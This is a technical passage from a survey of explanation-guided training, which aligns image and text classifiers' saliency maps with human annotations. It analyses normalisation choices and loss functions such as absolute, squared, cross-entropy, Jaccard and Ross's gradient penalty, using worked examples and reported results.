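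The choice of formula also changes reported localisation, so IoU figures from papers that scale or threshold maps differently are not comparable. Gao and colleagues divide each map by its maximum and score RES at a fixed threshold of 0.5. This rule keeps the head and the water in the gull map, giving an IoU of 1/2. With min-max scaling, the same threshold keeps only the water, and the IoU is 0. Dembinsky and colleagues instead compute the IoU of the min-max map at 101 thresholds and take the area under the resulting curve.

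Some researchers rescale the human map too. *CYBORG* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2021), which presents a method for telling real faces from generated ones, averages the regions that several people marked, blurs the result and scales it to run from 0 to 1. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2024) keeps the same range for irises and chest X-rays. This puts the human and model maps on one scale, but it discards the level of agreement among the people who marked the regions. A region that three of eight people marked in one picture can receive a 1, just like a region that all eight marked in another.

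### Keeping only the strongest saliency

A radiologist's box usually contains healthy tissue around the finding, so the two chest X-ray studies compare only the strongest part of the map with the box. *Learning from the Right Regions* keeps scaled values of at least 0.5, sets the others to 0, and penalises the share of the kept saliency that lies outside the box. Weak saliency therefore has no direct effect on the loss.

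In the gull picture, this rule removes the correction even though the penalty is at its maximum. The min-max map is (0.33, 0, 1, 0), so only the water passes the threshold and the penalty is 1. Slightly lowering the water's saliency leaves the penalty at 1, because the water still holds all the kept saliency. Raising the head's saliency also changes nothing until its raw value reaches 2.5 and passes the threshold. The gradient is therefore zero, as it is for any image whose strong saliency is all misplaced. This may not happen often, because real maps have many more cells and a large box will often contain at least one strong cell. The method did greatly improve localisation in practice.

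*Explanation-Aware Learning* instead ranks the cells, keeps the top half and sets each of those to 1. The gull map becomes (1, 0, 1, 0), with a penalty of 0.5. Since the ones replace the actual values, the penalty changes only when a cell enters or leaves the top half. Its gradient is zero everywhere else, so gradient descent can't use the loss as written. The maps did change with the strength of the explanation loss, so the software presumably handles the threshold differently, perhaps by keeping the continuous values of the selected cells. A second problem is that the formula keeps every cell whose value is at least the median. If Grad-CAM has set more than half of the cells to 0, the median is 0 and every cell is set to 1.

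A smooth curve can replace the hard threshold. Li and colleagues used a sigmoid, with threshold $\sigma$ and steepness $\omega$:

$$T_r = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\omega(S_r - \sigma))}$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\omega = 10$, the sigmoid turns the gull map, after division by the maximum, into about (0.50, 0.08, 0.99, 0.08). Every region now has a gradient, but the curve is almost 40 times steeper at the head, which sits on the threshold, than at the water. A larger $\omega$ imitates the hard threshold more closely and flattens the curve further for regions like the water. GAIN uses this soft mask to erase the highlighted part of the image, then trains the network to lower its class score for the rest. RES uses a similar curve, the hyperbolic tangent, to compare the map with the signed mask.

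### Relative and absolute saliency

With all four normalisations, multiplying a map by a positive number leaves the scaled map unchanged. A network can therefore no longer lower the explanation loss by shrinking all its scores by the same factor. It can still lower the loss while continuing to use the water, by adding saliency elsewhere.

Suppose training raises the head's raw saliency from 2 to 40 and changes nothing else. Dividing (40, 1, 4, 1) by its maximum gives (1, 0.025, 0.1, 0.025). The water's scaled score falls from 1 to 0.1 and the energy share rises from 0.25 to 0.87, but the water's raw saliency is still 4.

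Whether this matters depends on the picture. For a gull at sea, the head now outweighs the water by ten to one, so the water hardly affects the answer. A picture of a landbird over water has no gull's head to outweigh the water, so the water's 4 units in favour of "waterbird" may count as much as they did before. A good scaled map for the gull therefore can't be used to judge how much the water affects the answer in such pictures.

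Training can even favour adding saliency inside the relevant region over removing it outside. When only a quarter of the saliency is inside, as in the original gull map, a small increase on the head raises the energy share three times as much as an equal decrease on the water. In general, this ratio equals the saliency outside the region divided by the saliency inside it, so removal becomes more effective once more than half is inside. The prediction loss also discourages removal, since it rises for the gull when the model relies less on the water.

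Dividing by the maximum can further weaken the pressure to reduce the water's value, because the largest value becomes 1 whatever its raw size. If the loss is the sum of absolute differences between the scaled map and the relevance mask, the gull's loss is 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 = 2. Cutting the water from 4 to 3 changes the scaled map to (0.67, 0.33, 1, 0.33), and the loss is still 2. The head gets closer to its target, but the wing and sky move away from theirs, and with these particular numbers the changes cancel exactly. Raising the head from 2 to 3 instead lowers the loss to 1.75.

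A penalty on raw saliency would still count the full 4 on the water, but it would bring back the problem of scale.

### Negative evidence and empty maps

Grad-CAM's ReLU discards evidence against a class before any normalisation. Suppose a network has learned that water counts 4 units against "landbird" instead of 4 units for "waterbird". With two classes, the prediction depends only on the difference between their scores, so the shortcut is just as strong. But in the gull picture, the Grad-CAM map for "waterbird" shows nothing on the water, so the explanation loss does not penalise the shortcut. The map for "landbird" is also 0 there, because the ReLU sets the negative value to 0 and passes no gradient back from it.

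Computing the map from the difference between the two class scores would make this evidence visible, since subtracting −4 adds 4. Several loss variants in *Explanation-Aware Learning* use the difference between the scores for "disease" and "no disease". Dembinsky and colleagues instead take absolute values of the input gradients, so a negative gradient on the water also counts as misplaced saliency. Their map does not show whether increasing a pixel's value would raise or lower the score. The loss that Rao and colleagues adapted from Ross and colleagues keeps the signs during scaling but then removes them by squaring.

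CYBORG uses class activation maps without a ReLU, so the maps still contain negative values when Boyd and colleagues scale them to run from 0 to 1. If they use min-max scaling, a 0 marks the strongest evidence against the class rather than no influence. In the signed gull map, a region with no influence would get 0.33. Training that score towards 0 would then encourage the network to treat the background as evidence against the class. Signed masks have a related mismatch, because a map with values from 0 to 1 can't reach a target of −1.

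Some maps can't be scaled because the denominator is zero. If the weighted sum in Grad-CAM is negative everywhere, the ReLU returns a map of zeros, and dividing by its maximum or sum is zero divided by zero. Min-max scaling fails in the same way for any flat map. *Learning from the Right Regions* adds 0.00000001 to the denominator, which turns a flat map into zeros. Its penalty then divides by the total kept saliency, which is also zero, so the program needs a second safeguard or has to skip the image. Dembinsky and colleagues set constant maps to zero when they compute the IoU. The explanation loss also can't send a gradient back through an all-zero Grad-CAM map, because the ReLU blocks it.

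Nearly flat or nearly zero maps cause less obvious problems. Min-max scaling turns (1, 1, 1.01, 1) into (0, 0, 1, 0), so a trivial difference looks like a sharp focus on the water. A map of (0.0002, 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0001) scales to the same values as the original gull map, but the gradient of the loss with respect to its raw values is 10,000 times as large. An image that gives the network almost no evidence for the class can therefore have an outsized effect on an update.

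### Second derivatives

Training on a saliency map costs more than computing one. Where a Grad-CAM map is positive, a change in some network weight $\theta$ can affect both the feature maps $A^k$ and their importance weights $\alpha_k$:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta} = \sum_k \left( \alpha_k \frac{\partial A^k}{\partial \theta} + A^k \frac{\partial \alpha_k}{\partial \theta} \right)$$

The importance weights are derivatives of the class score, so the second term contains second derivatives. To compute it, the software has to store the backward pass that produced the map and then differentiate through that pass. *Explanation-Aware Learning* used batches of only 12 images because of this extra memory and the high resolution of the X-rays.

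Treating the importance weights as constants takes less compute because it removes the second term. In the gull example, the explanation loss can then only make the ripple feature respond less to the water, whereas with the full derivative it can also reduce the feature's importance weight directly.

*Learning from the Right Regions* kept the second derivatives for a convolutional network, EfficientNet-B1, and treated the weights as constants for three transformers. At the strongest setting of the explanation loss, the share of saliency inside the boxes rose from 0.14 to 0.63 for EfficientNet-B1 and from 0.05–0.10 to 0.40–0.57 for the transformers. Treating the weights as constants takes less computation and was still enough to shift saliency into the boxes. The comparison doesn't show what the second derivatives add, because no network was trained both ways.

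If a network averages its last feature maps and passes the averages through a single linear layer, as EfficientNet-B1 does, each Grad-CAM importance weight is a weight of that layer divided by the number of cells in a feature map. Class activation maps use the layer's weights directly and need no backward pass, which is why Boyd and colleagues chose them over Grad-CAM. Apart from the ReLU, the two methods' maps for such a network differ only by a constant factor, which normalisation removes.

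This shortcut doesn't work for input gradients, because the whole map is a derivative and treating it as a constant would leave the explanation loss with nothing to train. Integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up input gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, multiply the computation because each point on the path needs its own gradient. Rao and colleagues reduced this computation by using an $\mathcal{X}$-DNN, a type of network for which a single backward pass gives the exact result.

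## Losses that match the saliency map to the annotation

Once the saliency map and the mask share a scale, the most direct explanation loss gives each region a target value and penalizes the model for deviating from it. The target is 1 for relevant regions and, in many versions, 0 for all others. The versions differ in how the penalty grows with the size of the deviation, which affects where training changes the map most.

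### Absolute difference, squared difference and cross-entropy

Write $\hat S_r$ for the saliency of region $r$ after scaling to the range 0 to 1. GRADIA uses the absolute difference from the mask and CYBORG uses the squared difference. Rao and colleagues credit HAICS, the framework that collects scribbles, with a cross-entropy loss. Leaving aside constant factors, the three are

$$L_{\text{abs}} = \sum_r |\hat S_r - F_r|, \qquad L_{\text{sq}} = \sum_r (\hat S_r - F_r)^2, \qquad L_{\text{ce}} = -\sum_r F_r \log \hat S_r$$

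Training with these losses pushes the scaled saliency up where the gradient with respect to it is negative, and down where the gradient is positive.

| Loss | Gradient where F = 1 | Gradient where F = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | −1 | +1 |
| Squared difference | −2(1 − Ŝ) | +2Ŝ |
| Cross-entropy | −1/Ŝ | 0 |

The absolute difference gives the same size of gradient with respect to saliency for every region that doesn't match the annotation, however large the error. With the squared difference, the gradient grows in proportion to the error. Cross-entropy gives the largest gradient for relevant regions that have almost no saliency, and has no term for the rest of the image.

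The gull's map, divided by its maximum, is (0.5, 0.25, 1, 0.25), and the relevance mask contains only the head. The losses and their gradients are as follows.

| Loss | Value | Head | Wing | Water | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | 2.0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Squared difference | 1.375 | −1 | +0.5 | +2 | +0.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.69 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the absolute loss, the unmarked wing and sky together account for 0.5 of the 2.0.

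The gradients in the table are with respect to the scaled saliency values. A small cut in the water's raw saliency leaves the absolute-difference loss unchanged, because the water still scales to 1 and the changes elsewhere cancel. For each unit of raw saliency removed from the water, the squared-difference loss falls by about 0.06 and the cross-entropy loss by 0.25.

Cross-entropy has no term for the water, but it pushes the water's saliency down the most because the map is divided by its maximum. The gull's cross-entropy then equals the logarithm of the water's raw saliency minus the logarithm of the head's. The push on the water stops once the head's raw saliency equals the water's. A raw map of (4, 1, 4, 1) therefore has a loss of zero, even though the water is as salient as the bird. Rao and colleagues note more generally that this loss puts no explicit pressure on a model to avoid spurious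 features.

In the GRADIA paper, Gao and colleagues allow either the absolute or the squared difference but found the absolute one more robust to annotators' mistakes. They report that the squared difference could produce a high loss along the borders of a drawing, in areas that might not belong to the object. The gradients of the two losses are consistent with this. If an annotator draws the outline too wide, it may include a strip of sky with a target of 1 and saliency near 0. The squared loss's gradient with respect to saliency has a magnitude of about 2 on that strip and near 0 in regions that are nearly right, whereas the absolute loss's gradient has a magnitude of 1 in both.

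Disagreement between annotators has a similar effect. Suppose three of four annotators include the wing in their masks, and training uses all four masks in turn. The total absolute loss is lowest when the wing's saliency is 1, the majority's answer, whereas the total squared loss is lowest at 0.75, the average, because the dissenter lowers the target.

### Targets of −1

In RES, Gao and colleagues use the signed mask $H$, which assigns −1 to irrelevant regions and allows the loss to skip unmarked ones. For the gull, the absolute difference from $H$ is 0.5 on the head and 2 on the water, for a total of 2.5. This total is larger than the 2.0 above, even though the unmarked wing and sky no longer count.

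A little algebra explains why. When saliency lies between 0 and 1, the absolute difference is $1 - \hat S_r$ in a relevant region and $1 + \hat S_r$ in an irrelevant one. If $N$ is the number of marked regions and no region has both marks, the loss is

$$\sum_r F_r(1-\hat S_r) + \sum_r C_r(1+\hat S_r) \;=\; N - \sum_r H_r \hat S_r$$

This is a constant, minus a reward for saliency in relevant regions, plus a penalty for saliency in irrelevant ones. Replacing the target of −1 with 0 would lower the loss by 1 for each irrelevant region but leave every gradient unchanged, so the signed target does not discourage saliency there any more strongly. It does raise the reported loss, which can never fall below the number of irrelevant regions. An image with a large irrelevant area therefore has a high loss even when its map is perfect.

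Leaving out the unmarked regions does change training, because the wing and sky no longer cancel the benefit of a smaller value on the water. Cutting the water's raw saliency from 4 to 3 now lowers the absolute loss from 2.5 to about 2.33.

With the squared difference, the choice of −1 or 0 as the target for irrelevant regions matters. With a target of −1, an irrelevant region adds $(1 + \hat S_r)^2$ to the loss, with a gradient of $2(1 + \hat S_r)$. The gradient is 4 at a saliency of 1 and still 2 at a saliency of 0, where a target of 0 would give no gradient. The loss therefore pushes saliency down in an irrelevant region that is already correct at 0 as strongly as it pushes saliency up in a relevant region at 0.

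The leftover push is harmless for Grad-CAM, whose ReLU stops the map at zero. In a map that keeps its negative values, both the leftover push and the push from the absolute loss keep lowering values past zero, which can turn the water into evidence against "waterbird".

### HAICS and the role of the softmax

*Human-AI Interactive and Continuous Sensemaking* (Shen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) introduced HAICS as a browser-based tool that displays a classifier's saliency map and lets a person correct it by scribbling on it. The loss that Rao and colleagues attribute to HAICS covers only the marked pixels, which suggests that the method doesn't penalise irrelevant regions.

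A later method from much the same team makes this less clear. Liao, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *CNN Attention Guidance for Improved Orthopedics Radiographic Fracture Classification*, also sum a cross-entropy over marked pixels only, but they scale the class activation map with a softmax instead of dividing by its maximum:

$$p_r = \frac{e^{S_r}}{\sum_q e^{S_q}}, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{N_F}\sum_r F_r \log p_r, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial S_r} = p_r - \frac{F_r}{N_F}$$

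Here $N_F$ is the number of relevant regions. The softmax makes the values sum to 1 over the whole image, so values in the relevant regions can rise only if values elsewhere fall. Liao and colleagues give this as their reason for leaving unmarked pixels out of the sum.

For the gull's raw saliency of 2, 1, 4 and 1, the softmax gives 0.11, 0.04, 0.81 and 0.04. The loss is 2.21, and the gradients are −0.89 on the head, +0.81 on the water and +0.04 each on the wing and sky. Gradient descent therefore pushes the water's saliency down almost as strongly as it pushes the head's up, although the loss has no separate term for the water.

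Six of the seven HAICS authors worked on the later method, so HAICS probably used the same softmax, though the shared authorship doesn't prove it. If so, its loss did discourage saliency in irrelevant regions, and the version that Rao and colleagues tested is weaker than the original.

A cross-entropy loss could also penalize saliency in unmarked regions directly, by adding $-\log(1 - \hat S_r)$ wherever $F_r = 0$. But dividing the map by its maximum sets its highest point to exactly 1, so if that point lies outside the mask, as it does for the gull, the loss is infinite unless the program caps it.

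Liao and colleagues tested their method on X-rays of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone, and of the ankle. Each study contains several views of one patient's injury. They annotated the bone rather than the fracture, because some fractures are invisible on X-rays and healthy patients have none to mark. This lets them use the same mask for every class, including "no fracture". They also changed the network so that it weights each location by the softmax values when computing class scores, instead of averaging all locations equally. To separate the effect of this change from that of the explanation loss, they tested a version with the change but without the loss. The figures below are percentages of studies classified correctly, averaged over five training runs.

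| Training | Scaphoid | Ankle | Ankle, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.4 | 69.0 | 75.4 |
| Softmax weighting, no explanation loss | 78.8 | 70.4 | 80.5 |
| Explanation loss with scribbles | 83.2 | 80.4 | 87.0 |
| Explanation loss with boxes | 84.2 | 79.6 | 86.6 |
| Explanation loss with outlines | 83.0 | 79.6 | 86.1 |

The masks added 4 to 10 percentage points over the new architecture alone. At the second hospital, in the Netherlands, the architecture alone accounted for close to half of the gain. These figures use $\lambda = 1$ for the wrist and 0.5 for the ankle, which were at or near the best of the settings tried on the same test patients, so they slightly overstate the method's benefit. The test sets are also small, with 100 studies for each bone and 157 from the second hospital.

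The three kinds of annotation did about equally well, but scribbling along the scaphoid took 24 seconds per study, while drawing boxes took 31 and tracing outlines took 117. One example suggests what the masks corrected. The ordinary network identified a wrist fracture confidently and correctly, but its saliency lay on neighbouring bones and on the letter "R" that marks a right hand.

### Filling the whole marked region

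The absolute, squared and cross-entropy losses all reach their minimum when every relevant region has the same high saliency. Minimizing them therefore requires the model's evidence to lie inside the mask and to be spread evenly over it.

The penalty for leaving relevant cells empty can outweigh the penalty for saliency outside the mask. Consider a network that relies on a single cell of a 14 by 14 map in which 20 cells are relevant. If that cell lies outside the mask, the absolute difference is 21, with 1 from the misplaced cell and 20 from the empty relevant ones. If it lies on the gull's beak, the difference is 19. Moving all the evidence from the water to the bird therefore lowers the loss by only 2, and the remaining 19 comes from relevant cells that are still empty. The squared difference gives the same totals. Cross-entropy penalizes empty relevant cells even more, since a single one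 makes it infinite.

An even spread of saliency is a reasonable target if the marks cover exactly the evidence and all of it matters, as with a tight outline around a patch of diseased tissue. It is a poor target for a box, because the network also has to place saliency on the background inside the box. It can be wrong even for a perfect outline of a bird, because two species may have different bills but identical backs.

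The X-ray results show that the method can work even when the mask is much larger than the evidence. Liao and colleagues marked the fibula, a long bone, in the ankle images. A fracture occupies only a small part of it, yet accuracy rose by about ten points. They conclude that the network can still find the useful pattern inside an overly large region. That result probably depends on a moderate $\lambda$, which lets the prediction loss concentrate the evidence. At $\lambda = 5$, accuracy on the lower-resolution wrist images fell to between 80.0% and 81.8%. Rao and colleagues designed their Energy loss to avoid requiring saliency to spread evenly over the annotated region, and they compare it with the absolute and cross-entropy losses.

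### CYBORG

Boyd, Bowyer and Czajka changed the training images before they changed the loss in CYBORG. For *Human-Aided Saliency Maps Improve Generalization of Deep Learning* (2021), they asked people to mark the parts of an iris photograph that supported their judgement of whether the eye was genuine. They then blurred the photograph, most strongly where the fewest people had marked it. A network trained on the blurred images had an error rate of 16.37% on a competition's test set, compared with 29.78% for the competition's winner.

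CYBORG left the images sharp and put the human maps in the loss instead. For an image with human map $E$ and a probability $p_y$ for the correct class, its loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\sum_r (\hat S_r - E_r)^2 - \alpha \log p_y$$

Boyd and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and describe the two parts as equally weighted, but the first part can still have more influence. As written, it sums squared differences over the whole map and can reach several units, while a network that guesses between two classes has a prediction loss of only 0.69.

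To collect the human maps, Boyd and colleagues showed 363 people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site pairs of faces, one real and one generated. The participants chose the real or the fake face and highlighted the areas that supported their choice. They were right 69.2% of the time. In an earlier experiment with the same pairs but no highlighting, people had done no better than chance, so having to point to evidence may have helped. The researchers kept only the highlights from correct answers, which left 1,821 annotated training images.

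They trained four kinds of network ten times each and tested them on 100,000 real faces and 600,000 fakes from six generators. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), averaged over the six generators. AUC is the probability that the network rates a randomly chosen fake as more likely to be fake than a randomly chosen real face. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Network | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, seven times the data | CYBORG |
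|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Inception v3 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Xception | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

CYBORG outperformed ordinary training in 21 of the 24 combinations of network and generator. It also outperformed training on the larger set in 20 of the 24, and the exceptions were DenseNet and ResNet on two versions of StyleGAN2. Performance rose less when automatic outlines of the facial features replaced the human maps, so the human maps did more than direct the networks to the face in general.

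The detectors were still weak. On StarGANv2, one of the six generators, CYBORG's scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.51, no better than guessing. Boyd and colleagues describe all six generators as unseen in training, but about half of the fake training faces came from StyleGAN2. The extra data is also a weaker baseline than it appears, because it came from the same sources as the original set and made two of the networks worse.

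The group later applied the loss to irises and chest X-rays. With a squared loss in VISER, gaze maps reduced errors on fake irises, while hand-drawn maps slightly increased them. These results suggest that CYBORG's gains depend on the kind of human map as well as on the loss.

### Hinge loss on the words of a text

In text, the regions are words, and an annotator highlights the ones that support the label. Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019) argue in *Saliency Learning* that it is unrealistic to call any word completely irrelevant, even "the", but fairly easy to point out words that support an answer. Their loss therefore uses only relevance marks, and it constrains the sign of the saliency but not its magnitude.

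A text network represents each word as a vector of $d$ numbers, $X_{i1}$ to $X_{id}$ for word $i$. Ghaeini and colleagues take the derivative of the model's output $f$ with respect to each number and add them up to get the word's saliency. The explanation loss is

$$L_{\text{exp}} = \sum_i \max\Big(0,\; -F_i \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{ij}}\Big)$$

This hinge loss is zero unless a marked word has negative saliency, and then it grows linearly as the saliency becomes more negative. Suppose the task is to detect whether a sentence reports an event, and the annotator has marked "trial" in "The trial will start on March 13, the court said." If the saliency of "trial" is −0.3, the loss is 0.3. If it is +0.001, the loss is 0, even if the saliency of "March" is 5. The loss doesn't force the model to spread evidence evenly over the marked words, and it needs no normalisation to define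 its target. But it doesn't penalise reliance on unmarked words.

Ghaeini and colleagues tested the hinge loss on two event-detection datasets, ACE and ERE, and on two sets of fill-in-the-blank questions from children's books (CBT), where the missing word is a name or a common noun. The marks came from the existing task labels, which identify the words that signal an event or the word that fills the blank, so nobody highlighted words for this study. They applied the loss to the word vectors and to two later layers of a small convolutional network. Each cell below gives the result for ordinary training, then for training with the hinge loss. F1 combines precision and recall.

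| Dataset | Marked words with positive saliency | F1 | Correct detections lost when marked words are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 61.6% → 99.3% | 71.3 → 73.0 | 32.6% → 40.9% |
| ERE | 51.6% → 99.8% | 85.8 → 86.6 | 15.4% → 19.1% |
| CBT, names | 52.3% → 98.2% | 64.3 → 64.7 | 60.4% → 61.8% |
| CBT, common nouns | 47.8% → 99.1% | 42.8 → 43.1 | 57.4% → 60.4% |

Training with the hinge loss changed the sign of the saliency far more than the models' dependence on the marked words. The sign was positive about half the time before training and almost always positive afterwards. Removing the marked words eliminated only 1.4 to 8.3 points more of the models' correct detections after training than before.

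The definition of saliency may explain part of the gap. A positive sum of derivatives means that adding the same small amount to all $d$ numbers would raise the output. That change doesn't correspond to inserting or deleting a word, so a network can satisfy the loss without relying much more on the word.

### Jaccard loss on attention scores

In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) used a text model's attention weights as the saliency map and trained them to match which words people had highlighted. Their networks had a bidirectional recurrent layer before the attention layer.

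Attention weights come from a softmax and sum to 1 over the text, so if a person highlights five words, their weights can't all be 1. Nguyen and colleagues found that supervising the weights directly didn't work. They instead passed each raw score that enters the softmax through a sigmoid, which gives every word its own value $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1. The explanation loss uses $\beta$, while the prediction still uses the attention weights. Both $\beta$ and the attention weights depend on the same scores, so training one also changes the other.

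Highlighted words are usually a small minority, and a loss that treats all words alike would mostly consist of charges for the unmarked ones. Nguyen and colleagues instead chose a Jaccard loss, based on a version of IoU that needs no threshold:

$$J = \frac{\sum_i F_i\beta_i}{\sum_i \beta_i + \sum_i F_i - \sum_i F_i\beta_i} = \frac{\sum_i F_i\beta_i}{N_F + \sum_i (1-F_i)\beta_i}$$

Training should increase the overlap $J$, so the loss to minimise is $1 - J$. The paper prints $J$ itself as the loss, which needs its sign reversed. If $U$ is the denominator in the second form of the fraction, the gradient of $1 - J$ is $-1/U$ with respect to the saliency of a marked word and $+J/U$ for an unmarked one. Training therefore mainly raises the saliency of marked words while the overlap is small, and lowers the saliency of unmarked words more strongly as the overlap improves.

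The same formula works for images. On the gull's scaled map, $J$ is 0.5 divided by 2.5, or 0.2. The gradient is −0.4 on the head and +0.08 on each of the other regions, so the loss pushes the head's value up five times as strongly as it pushes the water's value down. The Jaccard loss still reaches its minimum only when every marked region has a value of 1, so it too pushes the map to fill the mask.

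Nguyen and colleagues tested the loss on hate-speech detection, restaurant reviews and e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Agreement with the human highlights improved on all three, while classification performance fell only on e-SNLI. They attribute this drop to the annotation instructions, which in some cases led people to leave out words that both sentences share. To decide whether "two children are on a rug" follows from a longer description, a model has to use the fact that both mention children and a rug, so training it to ignore shared words could remove relevant evidence.

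## Penalties on saliency in irrelevant regions

Annotators can often mark irrelevant regions more easily than they can mark all the relevant evidence. Someone who knows little about gulls, for example, can still mark the water as irrelevant. An outside-region penalty adds to the loss when the network's saliency falls in these irrelevant regions. Unlike the matching losses, it sets no target for saliency in the rest of the image, so the network can learn to use the beak, the wing or both.

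### The "right for the right reasons" objective

The 2017 loss of Ross and colleagues is the model for most later penalties. Write $C_{nd}$ for the irrelevance mask at input value $d$ of example $n$. The full objective is

$$L = \sum_{n,k} -y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(C_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

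The first term is the cross-entropy between the correct labels $y$ and the predicted probabilities $\hat y$, summed over examples and classes $k$. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small and does not depend on the annotations. Ross and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to 0.0001.

The middle term is the explanation loss. To compute it, the program sums the log probabilities of all the classes and differentiates the sum with respect to every input value. It then discards the derivatives outside the marked regions and sums the squares of the rest.

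Ross and colleagues considered making the gradients large in relevant regions instead. They decided against it because a good model can have small gradients even on relevant inputs when an example lies far from the decision boundary, and because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, whereas the gradients on irrelevant inputs should be zero. They also preferred a soft penalty to deleting the marked pixels, since the marks may be imprecise.

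The sum over log probabilities looks odd, because most saliency maps explain one class. Ross and colleagues report that log probabilities worked best and that summing over classes was slightly more stable than using only the predicted class. A little algebra suggests a reason. With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the first and $z$ the difference between the two class scores. Then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = (1-2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\log p = (1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}$$

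When the network is 99% sure of the first class, the factor multiplying the slope of $z$ is −0.98 for the sum but only 0.01 for the predicted class alone. Networks usually become very confident about their training images, so using the sum keeps the penalty at nearly full strength. However, the penalty vanishes when the network is undecided, because the factor is zero at $p = 0.5$ however steep $z$ is.

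### Shrinking the gradients instead of moving them

The penalty applies to raw gradients, so a network can lower it by shrinking its scores. Halving every score cuts the penalty to roughly a quarter. Any loss on an unscaled saliency map can be lowered in the same way.

The prediction loss counteracts this. Suppose a network has only two weights, $b$ for bird features and $w$ for water, and both features equal +1 in every training picture of a waterbird and −1 in every training picture of a landbird. If the annotator has marked the water as irrelevant, the penalty is $w^2$, ignoring the factor $(1-2p)$.

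| Weights | Cross-entropy per picture | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1, w = 3 | 0.018 | 9 |
| Halve both: b = 0.5, w = 1.5 | 0.127 | 2.25 |
| Move the weight to the bird: b = 4, w = 0 | 0.018 | 0 |

Halving both weights makes the cross-entropy seven times as large. Moving the weight from the water to the bird removes the whole penalty and leaves the cross-entropy unchanged. This move is possible only because the mask doesn't penalize saliency on the bird, and only if the network can learn bird features that separate the classes about as well as the water does. If it can't, the best available solution is to shrink the weights somewhat.

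The outcome also depends on $\lambda_1$. If the penalty is much larger than the cross-entropy, the cross-entropy is too weak to counter the shrinking, and Ross and colleagues found that the network then does no better than guessing. They couldn't choose $\lambda_1$ by the usual method of measuring accuracy on held-out images, because those images normally contain the same shortcut as the training set, so they advised balancing the two terms instead. An error of a factor of ten in $\lambda_1$ made little difference to accuracy.

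When the mask is 1 everywhere, it contains no human knowledge about regions, and the penalty can only shrink saliency. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, treats this mask as a special case and uses it to defend networks against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors.

Rao and colleagues normalise the map before squaring it, so shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't lower the penalty. On the gull, the penalty outside the head is then 0.25² + 1² + 0.25² = 1.125. As with any relative measure, though, extra saliency on the head can lower the penalty without reducing the saliency on the water.

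### What the 2017 penalty achieved

Ross and colleagues used a small network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units in all their experiments. Their clearest experiment used artificial images of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours. In the first class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row had three different colours. In the second class, neither condition held. Either rule was enough to classify every image, and with ordinary training the network learned the corner rule each time.

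Penalising saliency in the corners made the network switch to the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough when every training batch included annotated images. Over a wide range of penalty strengths and numbers of annotations, the network mixed the two rules, so a penalty that is too weak may reduce a shortcut without removing it.

Ross and colleagues also built Decoy MNIST, which adds grey squares to the digit images. The shade of the squares indicates the digit in the training set but is random in the test set. Without a penalty, the network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% in the test. With a penalty on saliency in the squares, test accuracy rose to about the 96% that the same network reached on ordinary digits.

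A third dataset joined two unrelated tables. Each of its 100 rows held four measurements of an iris flower and thirty of a breast tumour, and either set of measurements predicted the label. Test accuracy averaged 92% over 350 random splits, but fell to 81% when the flower measurements were removed from the test rows. After training with a penalty on the saliency of those measurements, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

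In each case the researchers had planted the shortcut or knew exactly where it was, so they could mark it perfectly. The experiments show that the penalty can steer a small network away from a known feature when another feature is enough to predict the label.

### Finding other explanations without annotations

Ross and colleagues proposed find-another-explanation for cases where nobody knows which regions are irrelevant. The procedure uses each trained model to make the mask for the next one.

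1. Train a network with an empty mask.
2. For every training example, mark the input values whose gradient is at least 67% as large as the largest one. This usually selects 2–5% of them.
3. Train a new network with a penalty on the marked values.
4. Add the values that the new network relies on to the mask, and repeat.

The procedure ends when accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. A person then picks the model with the best explanations, which requires comparing a few models instead of marking many images.

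On the coloured images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy explanations and did no better than guessing, as expected, because the data contain only two rules. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover the baseline accuracy, although the last networks in the series used the grey squares again for some images. On the joined flower and tumour data, the later networks did worse in training but better on test rows without the flower measurements. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, training accuracy mostly stayed high while test accuracy was unstable.

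The procedure cannot distinguish a shortcut from good evidence. If the first network uses the bird, the second must avoid the bird and may use the water instead. The order of the models therefore doesn't indicate their quality, and someone who knows the subject has to make the final choice.

### Influence functions and contextual decomposition

The same penalty works with other attribution methods in place of the input gradient. Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, use influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if someone altered one of its training examples. For a training example with prediction loss $\ell$, the influence on the weights is

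$$I = H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\, \ell$$

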